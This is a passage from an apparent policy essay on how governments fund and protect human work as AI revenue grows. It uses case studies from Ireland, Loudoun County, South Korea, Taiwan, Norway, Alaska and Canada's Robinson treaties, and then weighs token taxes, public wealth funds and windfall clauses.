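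Discretionary spending is the money Congress allocates each year to defence, transport, research, education and similar programmes. Dynan and colleagues assume that it rises only with inflation for the first ten years, then moves gradually over the next five towards growing in line with GDP. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, discretionary spending falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Under the Congressional Budget Office's method, which assumes that faster growth adds nothing to this spending, it falls to 4.0%.

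Governments probably won't abandon sectors that shrink. US defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending has shown none for six. Congress has repeatedly voted for enough money to keep up with the economy, even though no rule required it. This is fairly good evidence that governments share some of the gains from growth with public services.

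Congress only had to match growth of a few per cent a year, though, which is easier than keeping up with a fast-growing AI-run economy would be. If AI output grew by 10% a year and came to dominate GDP, a budget adjusted one year late would lose about 9% of its share of GDP. Steady total spending can also hide a shift of money from teachers to AI tutors.

Public services have also kept up partly because their workers could leave. Dynan and colleagues note that existing services often become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. If a school pays too little, its maths teacher may become an accountant, and the government has to offer more to replace her. If AI systems do the accounting, she has no other job to move to. Her school could stay fully staffed for years while her pay fell further behind, because no shortage of teachers would force the government to raise it. The reserved role would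 survive, but the people in it would become poor by the standards of their society.

### How far the comparison with farming holds

Governments can keep helping people after their industry has stopped mattering to the budget, as they have with farmers. Farm support raised farmers' incomes but did much less to keep people in farming. The number of agricultural workers in Japan fell from 14 million in 1955 to 2.6 million in 2004, while support tripled. In South Korea, the population of farm households fell from 13.3 million to 3.4 million. The number of farms in Norway fell in a similar way, although payments grew.

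Most governments did not object to having fewer farmers, as long as those who remained could make a living and the country produced enough food. A society that wanted humans to keep teaching and judging would consider a similar decline in those jobs a failure.

Japanese farming families also had income besides farm support. Farming supplied 71% of their income in 1955 but only 14% in 2004, and much of the rest came from jobs in factories, shops and offices. They could keep a small rice field because the rest of the economy needed their labour. Families in the protected human sector might have no second income except a benefit paid from the same AI revenue.

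Farmers' political strength had similar sources. They voted in countries whose governments still depended on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so neglecting any large part of the population was risky. In South Korea, fear of the communist North gave business another reason to keep the countryside content. If AI systems replaced most workers and soldiers, a group's political strength would depend more on its votes.

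The people who paid for farm support also had little reason to organize against it. Each consumer lost a small amount, and carmakers did not want to grow rice. AI companies would be more like the foreign exporters that pushed Japan to open its market, because they would want to do the protected work themselves. Unlike those exporters, they might also be paying for the human-run schools they wanted to replace.

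## How do governments treat the few technology companies that fund them?

A few governments already get much of their money from a handful of technology companies, and they have treated those companies very differently. Ireland's government spent eight years in court trying to avoid collecting about €13 billion in tax from Apple. A county in Virginia made it harder to build data centres, which help pay for its schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, politicians have competed to share out the money from a boom in AI chips. Companies seem to have the most influence where they can easily move their taxable profits, though a few cases can't establish a general rule.

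### How AI revenue differs from oil revenue

Oil deposits can't move, and the state often owns the company that extracts the oil, so an oil-funded government can collect its money without much bargaining. Governments would collect most AI revenue from private companies, which can lobby and threaten to leave. The fiscal contract predicts that these companies will gain influence, especially if mobile taxpayers get better terms, as Bates and Lien argue.

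| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Usually the state | Mostly private companies and their shareholders |
| What can move | Not the oil field, though a company can pump more elsewhere | Patents and profits quickly, new data centres within a few years, chip factories much more slowly |
| Does it run out? | Yes | No, but chips age quickly and competition can wipe out profits |
| Need for workers | Few in the industry, but many in the army and civil service | Few in an AI-run company, and perhaps eventually few in the army and civil service |

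Before governments took control of their oil in the 1970s, they had to deal with private companies too. When Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, Western oil companies boycotted Iranian oil and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's oil income collapsed. Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in 1953, and a group of Western companies then took over running the industry. A country that taxed an AI company heavily might face a milder version of this boycott, because the company could serve the same customers from data centres elsewhere.

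AI's profits may also be less durable than oil's. AI has no reserve that can run out, but if several companies offer equally good models, competition will force them to cut prices, and most of the gain from AI will go to their customers. The government would then have to tax those customers, which would make it less dependent on a few firms.

No government yet depends on an AI-run economy, but Ireland, Loudoun County, South Korea and Taiwan show how governments behave towards a few very large taxpayers. People still run the companies that fund these places, which sell phones, medicines, computer chips and server space. Ireland taxes the most mobile part of the industry, its profits and patents, so company influence should be easiest to find there.

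### Ireland and Apple

Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of its total tax revenue, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Ten corporate groups paid 59% of the corporation tax, or nearly a fifth of all tax revenue. Those groups provided about 43,000 jobs, less than 2% of the national total.

Ireland's tax authority doesn't publish what each company pays. In *More concentration, more risk*, Cronin (2026), an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, estimated that three groups paid about €13 billion in corporation tax in 2024, or 46% of the total, and that two technology companies paid nearly €11 billion of that. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) identifies the three as Apple, Microsoft and the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

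Losing one of the two technology companies could push Ireland's budget into deficit. Excluding back taxes from Apple, the government had a surplus of €3.8 billion in 2025, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. The two companies paid an average of about €5.5 billion each in 2024. The Journal's *Just two companies could be paying 40% of Irish corporation tax* quotes the council's warning that Ireland may not always be a key part of these companies' structures. Companies can also pay less tax without leaving. The ten groups that paid the most in 2022 paid €13.6 billion that year and €11.6 billion in 2023.

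In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in tax from Apple. The Commission found that Irish tax rulings had let Apple assign most of its European profits to head offices that existed only on paper and paid tax nowhere. The sum was more than Ireland then collected in corporation tax in a year, but the Irish government appealed, arguing that it had given Apple no special treatment and that the Commission was interfering in national tax policy. The government won in a lower court in 2020 but lost the case in 2024. By the end of 2025 it had received about €12.6 billion.

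Refusing the money could have made sense even for a government that cared only about revenue. €13 billion is less than one of the two technology companies would pay in two and a half years at its 2024 level. If a company like Apple had left because the government collected the money, the government could have lost more than it gained. But these companies paid much less in 2016, so ministers would have had to foresee how fast the payments would grow.

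Dependence probably explains only part of Ireland's decision to appeal. The Dutch and Luxembourg governments also went to court over similar orders concerning Starbucks and Fiat, although neither company mattered much to their budgets. Ireland had attracted foreign companies with low taxes since the 1950s, and its parliament backed the Apple appeal. Without the dependence, the government would probably still have defended its tax rulings, but would have had more trouble explaining to voters why it was turning down so much money.

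Irish voters have had more influence over how the government spends the tax. The Irish Times' *Government plans to spend almost 90% of corporate tax windfall, says Ifac* (2026) reports that the government plans to save only €1 in every €8 of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. In 2025 it spent €3.9 billion more than it had forecast, with overruns in most departments. The fiscal council wants it to save more, partly because the population is ageing. Spending this much is almost the opposite of neglecting citizens because the government no longer needs their taxes, but it leaves public services more exposed if one of the large companies moves its profits.

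Ireland has since raised its tax rate on large companies from 12.5% to 15%, but only under an international agreement on a minimum tax. Cronin cites an estimate that the increase could bring in another €5 billion a year. The companies' threat to leave seems to have weakened once other countries raised their rates too, leaving fewer places with lower taxes.

### Data centres in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, near Washington, has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. In 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors reported that data centres supplied up to 31% of local revenue where the industry was well established, with the highest share in Loudoun. Potomac Local (2026) reports that data centres in neighbouring Prince William County are expected to contribute $549.7 million, about 28% of general fund tax revenue.

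The money comes mainly from a tax on the computers. For every $100 of assessed value, Loudoun charges $4.15 a year on data-centre equipment and $0.805 on homes (Loudoun Coalition, *FY 2027 Budget Overview*, 2026). The home rate is $0.865 in Prince William (Prince William County, *FY2027 Budget*) and $0.895 in nearby Fauquier (Fauquier County, *FY 2027 Adopted Budget*, 2026). The owner of a $750,000 house therefore pays about $6,040 in Loudoun, $450 less than in Prince William and $675 less than in Fauquier. Data centres are one possible reason for Loudoun's lower rate. Another is its expensive homes, which bring in a lot of money even at a low rate.

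Other counties have also used the revenue to cut residents' taxes. WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025) describes a plan to raise the rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 while lowering the rates on vehicles, restaurant meals and homes. The increase would raise $18 million, and the vehicle tax cut alone would cost $13.2 million.

Loudoun has also spent some of its money on human work. Its proposed budget for fiscal 2026 added 240 county jobs, raised sheriff's deputies' pay by an average of 8% and gave the schools all the money they requested, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. In effect, a tax on computers was paying for teachers and deputies. This resembles the subsidy in a protected human sector, except that data-centre companies don't want to run the schools themselves.

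Despite all this revenue, Loudoun's elected supervisors tightened the planning rules in March 2025, after residents complained about noise, power lines and enormous buildings near their homes. Until then, companies could build data centres in some parts of the county without the supervisors' approval if their plans met the zoning rules. Each new project now needs a public hearing and a vote. In Prince William, the chair of the county board lost her party's primary in 2023 after supporting a vast data-centre development, which showed nearby politicians the risk of backing such projects.

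The supervisors could follow voters at a fairly low cost, mainly the risk of losing future revenue, because the existing data centres couldn't leave. A company that has paid for land, buildings and power connections won't abandon them just because its next project needs a vote. Its existing sites may even become more valuable if new ones become harder to find.

It still depends on companies replacing their computers. A data centre with equipment assessed at $100 million owes $4.15 million a year, but would owe about $2.1 million if that value fell by half as the machines aged. The county set up a fund in 2023 to protect itself against such swings and proposed to put $47.7 million into it in fiscal 2026.

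Loudoun would probably have restricted these data centres sooner if they had paid little tax, but its dependence on the revenue did not stop it from adopting the planning rules. Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* describes another Virginia county that both used data-centre revenue for a tax cut and required a special permit for any further projects.

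### Chip profits in South Korea

South Korea's government depends on two companies that would find it even harder to leave. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the world's memory chips, and demand from AI data centres has sharply increased their profits. In the first half of 2026, Samsung earned an operating profit of 146.7 trillion won and SK hynix earned 98.2 trillion won, according to *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026).

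Korea's finance ministry expects corporate tax revenue to more than double, from 101.3 trillion won in 2026 to 216.7 trillion in 2027 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Corporate tax revenue would exceed income tax revenue for the first time since 2012. Based on the government's budget figures, corporate tax would supply about 37% of national tax revenue and income tax about 31%.

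This revenue could fall as quickly as it rose. Corporate tax revenue fell by 40% between 2022 and 2024, when the chip market slumped. A similar fall from the level forecast for 2027 would cost the government 86 trillion won, more than a tenth of that year's budget.

The boom has also raised income tax revenue, which grew by 12.2 trillion won in the first seven months of 2026, while corporate tax revenue grew by 4.4 trillion. Large bonuses for chip workers may explain part of the difference, since SK hynix agreed in 2025 to pay a tenth of its operating profit in bonuses. Chip companies still need skilled engineers, who can demand a share of the profit and then pay tax on it, but an AI-run company might have very few employees whose pay could be taxed.

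#### Spending on the industry

Some of the revenue is going back to the industry that produced it. The government proposed to spend 21.3 trillion won in 2027 on semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, such as robots. 赵 puts the comparable figure for 2026 at 10.8 trillion in *借半导体红利重注AI！*, a Chinese-language report on the budget. In the same proposal, total spending grew by about 13% and civil servants' pay by 3.9%, the biggest pay rise since 2011. The government also planned to employ 3,851 more people. Human work in government gained in absolute terms but fell behind the budget as a whole, as British pensioners once fell behind workers. One year is too short to establish a trend.

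Dependence on chip revenue may not explain South Korea's extra spending on AI. Governments that get little tax from chipmakers are also spending heavily on AI, and South Korea has supported its chip industry for decades. The government would probably have raised AI spending without the windfall, though it might not have been able to double it.

The companies have made concessions of their own. According to *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026), Samsung and SK have promised to invest 4,755 trillion won in chips and AI infrastructure, partly to support the government's plan to develop poorer regions. The plan includes four factories in the southwest, a stronghold of the ruling Democratic Party. A company that could easily leave the country would be less likely to let politics influence where it builds.

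#### Sharing the money with citizens

The government wanted to put 162.3 trillion won from the windfall into a new Future Fund, meant to support growth industries and poorer regions, while the opposition People Power Party wanted to repay government debt. In December 2026 the parties agreed to create the fund but to let the government change only 20% of its spending without parliament's approval, down from 30%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The fund is likely to start with 201.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

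Under the government's original proposal, 104.4 trillion won would have sat unspent in the fund. Critics called this a slush fund that could escape parliamentary control. Their complaint recalls how oil states have used money that few people could trace. But here, elected opponents noticed the problem and forced the government to compromise.

Days after parliament passed the budget, the ruling party's chairman proposed giving part of the money directly to citizens as a national dividend, or "K-Bonus". Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*, reports that the party wants the dividend because household incomes have fallen after adjusting for inflation, despite the chip boom. The opposition criticised the idea, and a budget researcher said that the Future Fund's flexible spending rules could not be used to pay for it.

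Some people object that the profits do not belong to the public. When the South Korean president's policy chief suggested a national dividend in May, a business professor who helps lead a presidential committee on regulation said the idea came from a feudal view of companies and violated shareholders' rights (박, 2026, *국민배당은 봉건적 기업관 산물*). The country's labour minister, by contrast, argues that the gains from AI should benefit as many people as possible (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*).

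Investors may limit what governments can do even when factories cannot move. Korean shares fell sharply on the day of the policy chief's remarks, according to 김 (2026), in *김용범 정책실장 'AI 세수 환원' 언급에, '팔천피' 눈앞서 급락*. But analysts also blamed overheated chip stocks, tension in the Middle East and worries about American inflation, so the remarks may have had little effect. The ruling party still returned to the idea seven months later.

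South Korea's government might have offered cash even without the chip windfall. In 2025 it gave people spending vouchers worth at least 150,000 won each, although tax revenue was falling short of forecast. The windfall made a larger payment easier to afford, but voters' complaints about their incomes better explain why the party wanted one.

### Taiwan's competing handouts

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its politicians have gone further in promising to share the proceeds. In August 2026, President Lai Ching-te announced that the next budget would give every resident NT$10,000, at a total cost of NT$235.7 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget* (2026). He credited strong growth in AI-related industries, and the cabinet calls the payment an "AI dividend".

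The Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, then proposed twice as much. Parliament passed the party's bill by 50 votes to 46 in November, shortly before local elections, as reported in 台灣好新聞's *國民黨突破「綠白合」 立院三讀「普發2萬元」* (2026). Thirteen members of the ruling party missed the vote, some because they were campaigning. The bill would have failed if all thirteen had voted against it.

The larger payment would cost more than NT$470 billion, but the cabinet had a usable surplus of only NT$85.7 billion. On 4 December the premier refused to sign the law. His government objected that it would have to borrow the money and leave future generations with the debt, and that parliament had passed the bill without proper discussion (許, *立院三讀通過普發2萬特別條例*, 2026). The Kuomintang replies that higher tax receipts leave room for the payments (EconoTimes, *Taiwan President Lai Ching-te Urges Opposition to Halt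 NT$20,000 Bill Push*, 2026).

Retired farmers have benefited from the same competition. The cabinet wanted to raise their monthly allowance to NT$10,000, but in November parliament chose NT$15,000 (陳, 2026, *立院三讀老農津貼加碼至1萬5*). Farmers' importance as taxpayers can hardly explain the increase, because farming is such a small part of Taiwan's economy.

Taiwan's government had made similar payments before, NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, each time after collecting more tax than it had forecast. Without the surpluses, it would probably have made smaller payments or none. But the chip companies do not supply all of the extra money. *Tax revenue surges amid boom in stock market* (Hsu, 2026) reports that tax revenue in August 2026 was 28.9% higher than a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from a tax on share trading. Many of the people paying that tax were ordinary investors,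 although they were mostly trading because of the AI boom.

In both countries, voters have pushed politicians to give them money, and there is no sign that companies used their tax payments to stop this. But most of the proposals offer cash, which does nothing to preserve human work. South Korea's parliament did set aside part of a 2.9 trillion won package for job creation, according to *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* (2026). The whole package, which also covers housing and consumer finance, equals about 1.4% of the money going into the Future Fund.

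### American chip sales to China

The United States has allowed sales of restricted chips in exchange for a share of the revenue. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China on security grounds. In July, it agreed to allow the sales. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

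Critics questioned whether the first arrangement was legal, because the constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for processing export licences. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the payments would give the government an incentive to approve exports that strengthened Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said they would make American security principles look negotiable.

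The administration had other reasons to allow the sales. Its officials argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that Chinese companies should continue to rely on American technology. It was also negotiating with China over rare earth minerals, and Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied hard. The administration promised to allow the H20 sales weeks before the revenue share became public, and selling the chip to China had been legal until April. So it might well have approved these exports without any payment, though it is less clear what it would have done about the H200.

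The government did not depend on this money either. If Chinese customers bought $15 billion of chips a year, a 15% share would be $2.25 billion, less than 0.05% of federal revenue. The actual sums were much smaller at first because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them between August and October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million. There was no obvious public demand for the exports, so this case is better evidence about bargaining between the government and a company than about voters or fiscal dependence.

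It nevertheless points to a danger for human-run courts and schools. Like an export ban, a rule that only people may act as judges exists for reasons other than revenue, and companies would gain if the government lifted it. If an AI company offered 15% of its revenue from automated courts in return for an exemption, the government would collect that money on top of ordinary taxes. In the earlier budget example, the restriction blocks 47 units of AI output in year 50 and costs the government 14 units in lost tax. If AI companies also offered 15% of the blocked output, that cost would rise to 21 units.

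## What could make the protection outlast the government's need for human taxpayers?

A government may sincerely promise to keep paying for human teachers and judges, but its successors can drop the promise if they would lose little by doing so. A commitment device is a rule or institution that gives people a lot to lose if they later break a promise. Norway, Alaska and Canada have each tried to bind future governments to sharing money from natural resources in a particular way. Norway has mostly kept to its rule, Alaska has kept half of its promise, and Canada ignored its own for well over a century.

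### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts all the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. The government can use the fund for its yearly budget, but over time it should withdraw only what the fund is expected to earn after inflation. Officials estimated that return at 4% a year until 2018 and have estimated it at 3% since. If the estimate is right, the fund never runs out. The rule also separates spending from the oil price, because the amount available depends on the size of the fund, not on that year's oil sales.

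By the end of 2025 the fund held about 21,500 billion kroner, or roughly $370,000 for each resident, according to Blöchliger and Jin, who surveyed Norway's economy for the OECD. Withdrawals paid for 3% of public spending on the mainland economy in 2001 and 24% in 2025. The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* puts the share slightly higher and forecasts 26.8% for 2026. The government has kept to the rule, recently withdrawing less than 3% of the fund a year, but the fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. For 2027 the government wants to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

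Norway's spending rule limits how fast the country uses up its savings but not how dependent the budget becomes on them. Venstre, a small liberal party, argues that the 3% limit no longer restrains anyone because the fund has grown so large. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Venstre vil ha strengere handlingsregel*, the party wants to lower the limit to 2.5% and cap the fund's share of state spending at a quarter.

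Depending on the fund is risky because its value can fall. In 2025 it fell from over 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, before recovering. If the fund permanently lost 30% of its value and the government kept withdrawing the same percentage, the government would eventually have to replace about 8% of its budget. The guideline allows it to spread such an adjustment over several years.

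A majority in parliament could abandon the rule, because it is a political guideline and not part of the constitution. Governments exceeded it in 2020 to pay for pandemic measures, then returned to it. But the rule has been fairly easy to follow, because a growing fund has let them spend more without breaking it. Following it may become harder. Blöchliger and Jin report official projections that withdrawals from the fund will shrink relative to the mainland economy from about 2030, while the yearly cost of pensions and health care will rise by about 4% of GDP by 2060.

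A fund like this would give AI companies less power over a government. If a company moves its profits from one country to another, the first country loses tax revenue, but shareholders still receive the same dividend. A government that saved its AI taxes and bought shares around the world would gradually replace tax revenue that companies could move abroad with dividends.

The government would not gain any new reason to listen to its citizens, though, because it doesn't need anyone's consent to collect investment income. Norway has avoided this problem so far because taxes on the mainland economy still covered about 69% of non-oil spending in 2025. The rule also doesn't specify what the money should be spent on, so a government could follow it and still replace every teacher with an AI tutor.

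### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. Supporters wanted to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting the oil money that was about to arrive.

The constitution is much less strict about the fund's earnings. In 1980 the legislature decided to use them to pay residents a dividend, with larger payments to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that the unequal payments violated equal protection, so in 1982 the state sent everyone the same amount, $1,000.

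The law sets out a formula for later payments. The state adds up the fund's income over five years, takes 21% of the total, sets aside half of that for dividends and divides that half equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividend pool would be $2.1 billion. With 600,000 recipients, each would get $3,500.

The state followed the formula for more than three decades. The dividend was very popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no statewide sales tax, so when oil prices collapsed after 2014 it had few other sources of revenue.

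In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker, who faced a deficit of several billion dollars, vetoed nearly half of it. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but did not. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what people had expected.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend law to pay residents automatically, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017). The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The framers of Alaska's constitution had considered it "a fiscal evil" to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because this took control of spending away from elected officials. The 1976 amendment exempted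 money going into the fund but not money coming out, so the legislature has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can cut it.

The state has paid less than the formula amount every year since. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised full dividends, but the legislature never approved them. That same year, the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for government, so dividends now come out of the same money as schools and roads. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and was back to $1,000 in 2025. In 2026 the legislature set it at $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026). American prices have more than tripled since 1982, so $1,200 buys little more than a third of what the first dividend did.

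Cutting a dividend is a harsh way to balance a budget because everyone loses the same amount, whatever their income. A $2,000 cut takes 10% of a $20,000 income but 1% of a $200,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, makes a similar case for the dividend, noting that the richest fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in investment and other property income in 2024, compared with about $1,300 for the middle fifth. Most households have nothing else that would replace the dividend.

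The fund's principal has survived the same budget crisis, almost certainly because a constitutional rule protects it and a governor can't veto that rule. The dividend had only its popularity to protect it, which was enough only while the state had money for everything else. In Alaska, the dividend also competes for money with the kind of work a protected human sector would include, such as teaching. A society that promised its citizens both cash and human-run schools from the same AI revenue should expect the same competition.

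### The Robinson treaties

Anishinaabe communities north of Lakes Huron and Superior received a stronger legal promise in 1850. Under two treaties negotiated by William Benjamin Robinson, they ceded a vast territory to the Crown, the government acting in the monarch's name. In return they got an immediate payment and a permanent annuity, which would rise if the land produced enough revenue for the government to pay more without a loss. The annuity could reach one pound, or four dollars, a person, or more if the Crown chose.

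The annuity reached $4 a person in 1875 and then stopped rising, while the territory produced enormous wealth from mining and timber. If the annuity had grown by only 3% a year, it would have been about $330 by 2024.

The governments had little reason to raise the annuities. After Canada became a federation in 1867, Ontario collected most of the revenue from the land while the federal government paid the annuities, and the two disputed who owed any increase. Nobody had to calculate each year what the land had earned. The communities had few ways to object. Between 1927 and 1951, federal law made it an offence to raise money for claims like theirs without official permission, and most First Nations people could not vote in federal elections until 1960 unless they gave up their legal status.

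In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously that the Crown had dishonourably breached the treaties. The Crown has to consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase, and it may pay more than four dollars. The judges also held that the claims had not expired, despite their age.

By then the Huron communities had agreed to a settlement of 10 billion Canadian dollars for past losses, with the federal and Ontario governments each paying half. The Superior communities had not settled, and the court gave the governments six months to negotiate with them or set an amount that judges could review. The governments set the amount at $3.6 billion in January 2025, and the communities went back to court.

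Courts can therefore enforce a promise against a government that no longer needs the people it made the promise to. But they may take so long that several generations die without receiving the money. The government also controlled much of what enforcement depended on, including the accounts and, for 24 years, whether the communities could raise money for a lawyer.

A promise to fund human schools would need both an exact formula, which the Robinson annuities lacked despite being legally binding, and a binding right to payment, which Alaska's dividend lacked despite having an exact formula. For example, it could create a right to a fixed share of AI revenue, with published accounts and an independent body that could sue if the money failed to arrive.

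Even then, a late judgment would do less for human work than it did for the annuities. A court can order a government to pay an old debt with interest, but if the teaching profession had disappeared eighty years earlier, nobody would be left to train new teachers.

### Giving citizens the money and taxing part of it back

A government could give all its resource money to citizens and then tax some of it back, instead of promising to spend it well. The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed this for Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria had earned huge sums from oil, yet the share of people living on less than a dollar a day had risen from about 36% in 1970 to nearly 70% in 2000. The economists blamed waste and corruption, and suggested dividing the oil revenue equally among adults. The government would then have to raise taxes, as governments without oil do. *Oil to Cash* (2015),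 by Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz, develops the idea further and recommends regular, universal payments that the government taxes as income.

This doesn't change how much money people get overall. Suppose a government collects $10,000 of AI revenue per adult and needs $6,000 of it for public services. It can keep the $6,000 and pay out $4,000, or pay out $10,000 and collect $6,000 in tax. People end up with $4,000 either way.

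If the government takes its share before paying the dividend, it can waste another $1,000 per adult by quietly paying a smaller dividend, and few people will know what the dividend should have been. If it pays the money out first, it has to raise everyone's tax bill from $6,000 to $7,000 to get the same $1,000. The experiments on ownership suggest that people watch officials more closely when they regard the money as theirs, and they should feel that more strongly once it has reached their bank accounts.

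It's less clear that the plan would restore citizens' bargaining power. When workers refuse to pay income tax, the government can't easily stop their wages, because employers pay them. But the government would pay the dividend itself, so it could deduct any unpaid tax on the dividend from the next payment. If it paid the dividend in January and collected the tax in December, a tax strike would work for less than a year. If it deducted the tax before paying, as employers in many countries do with wages, a strike would be impossible.

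The government could also stop paying altogether, or let inflation reduce the value of the payments. Iran cut its energy subsidies in 2010 and began paying nearly every resident the equivalent of about $45 a month. It fixed the amount in rials, and within a few years high inflation had wiped out most of the payment's value.

Distributing the money would therefore help mainly by making voters better informed and more attentive. This is useful in a democracy, where voters can remove a government that raises the tax without a good reason, but a ruler who did not have to face voters could end the scheme as easily as he started it. The plan also does nothing to reserve work for people, and might make that harder, because a voter who has to hand back $6,000 a year for public services may well ask whether AI could run the schools for $2,000.

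### Proposals for AI revenue

Several proposals would give people a claim on AI's gains. All could support incomes, but they differ in who could undo them, and none was designed to keep people doing the work.

| Proposal | Who could undo it | What that would cost them | Effect on human roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | A majority in parliament | Revenue, which grows as people use more AI | Makes some AI services slightly more expensive |
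| Public wealth fund | A majority in parliament, unless the constitution protects the fund | Future investment income | None, unless the fund has to pay for human-run services |
| Windfall clause | The company that made the promise, unless someone can enforce it | Reputation, and damages if the promise is a contract | None, unless the recipients pay for human work |
| Citizen-held shares | Parliament by taxing or seizing them, or citizens by selling them | A fight with millions of owners, and perhaps compensation | None, and owners may gain from automation |

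#### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. AI companies already charge many customers by the token, and the tax would be added to that charge. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. Only final consumers would face the tax, so businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt.

The cloud providers that run the models would count the tokens and report the total, to stop companies from underreporting. If they couldn't verify the count from outside, they would apply an average rate for that type of model, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system itself. The tax would apply where people use the AI, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters or patents, as it can with much corporate tax. Countries without AI companies could also collect it. But people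 who run models on their own computers buy no tokens, and Irwin and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

One proposal is for governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Passing it early also makes sense because companies may have less power to block it now than later. A government that loses this incentive may stop spending the money on its people, but it will still want the money, and a token tax would bring in more every year. An early token tax would therefore probably survive, but it wouldn't ensure that schools got any of the revenue.

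A 10% tax on AI would do little to protect human roles directly. If an AI tutor cost $500 a year and a human teacher cost $8,000 per pupil, the tax would raise the tutor's price to $550, still far below the teacher's. Korinek and Lockwood discuss using taxes to make labour-replacing technology more expensive, so that companies develop tools that help workers instead. They expect this to stop working once AI has severely reduced the value of labour, which is when a protected human sector would need the most help.

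#### Public wealth funds

Korinek and Lockwood see public funds that own shares in AI companies as a form of insurance. If AI replaces most workers, the shares become more valuable as revenue from taxes on labour falls. The shares earn little if AI disappoints, but in that case wages and the taxes on them hold up.

Owning shares also avoids a problem with taxing existing wealth. A surprise levy on capital that companies have already built is efficient in theory, because it can't discourage them from building it. But a government that imposes one levy may impose another, and investors who expect that will invest less. A government that buys shares with its tax revenue gets part of the same gain without making investors expect a levy.

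Parliament could still spend the fund. That would sacrifice future income, but a government facing an election might not mind. This is why Alaska's constitutional protection matters. South Korea's new Future Fund already lets the government change a fifth of the fund's spending without parliament's approval.

A public fund could also turn the government against restrictions on AI. In the earlier budget example, keeping AI out of courts and classrooms blocks 47 units of AI output in year 50 and costs the government 14 units in tax. If the fund owned a fifth of the AI companies, and all of the remaining 33 units would have been profit, the restriction would cost the government nearly 7 more units. Norway's fund mostly avoids this conflict by investing abroad, where profits hardly depend on Norwegian law.

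Of the four proposals, a wealth fund is probably the easiest to adapt to human work. Parliament could give human-run schools or courts an endowment, like those of rich universities. Paying 100,000 teachers $60,000 each costs $6 billion a year, so a fund that paid out 3% annually would need $200 billion. If the fund held shares in AI companies, its payments would tend to rise with the AI-run economy, and teachers would not have to rely on a subsidy linked only to prices. Its trustees could have a legal duty to spend the money on human staff and the right to sue a government that tried to take it.

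#### Windfall clauses

In a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. For example, it might promise to give away half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion today). A company might agree mainly because such profits seem unlikely when it makes the promise, so the promise costs it almost nothing at that point.

Korinek and Lockwood list windfall clauses among the measures to prepare before AI displaces most labour. They think these commitments could help fund the transition if consumption taxes fall short, and might later provide a basis for sharing the output of more autonomous systems. They also stress that the commitments are voluntary.

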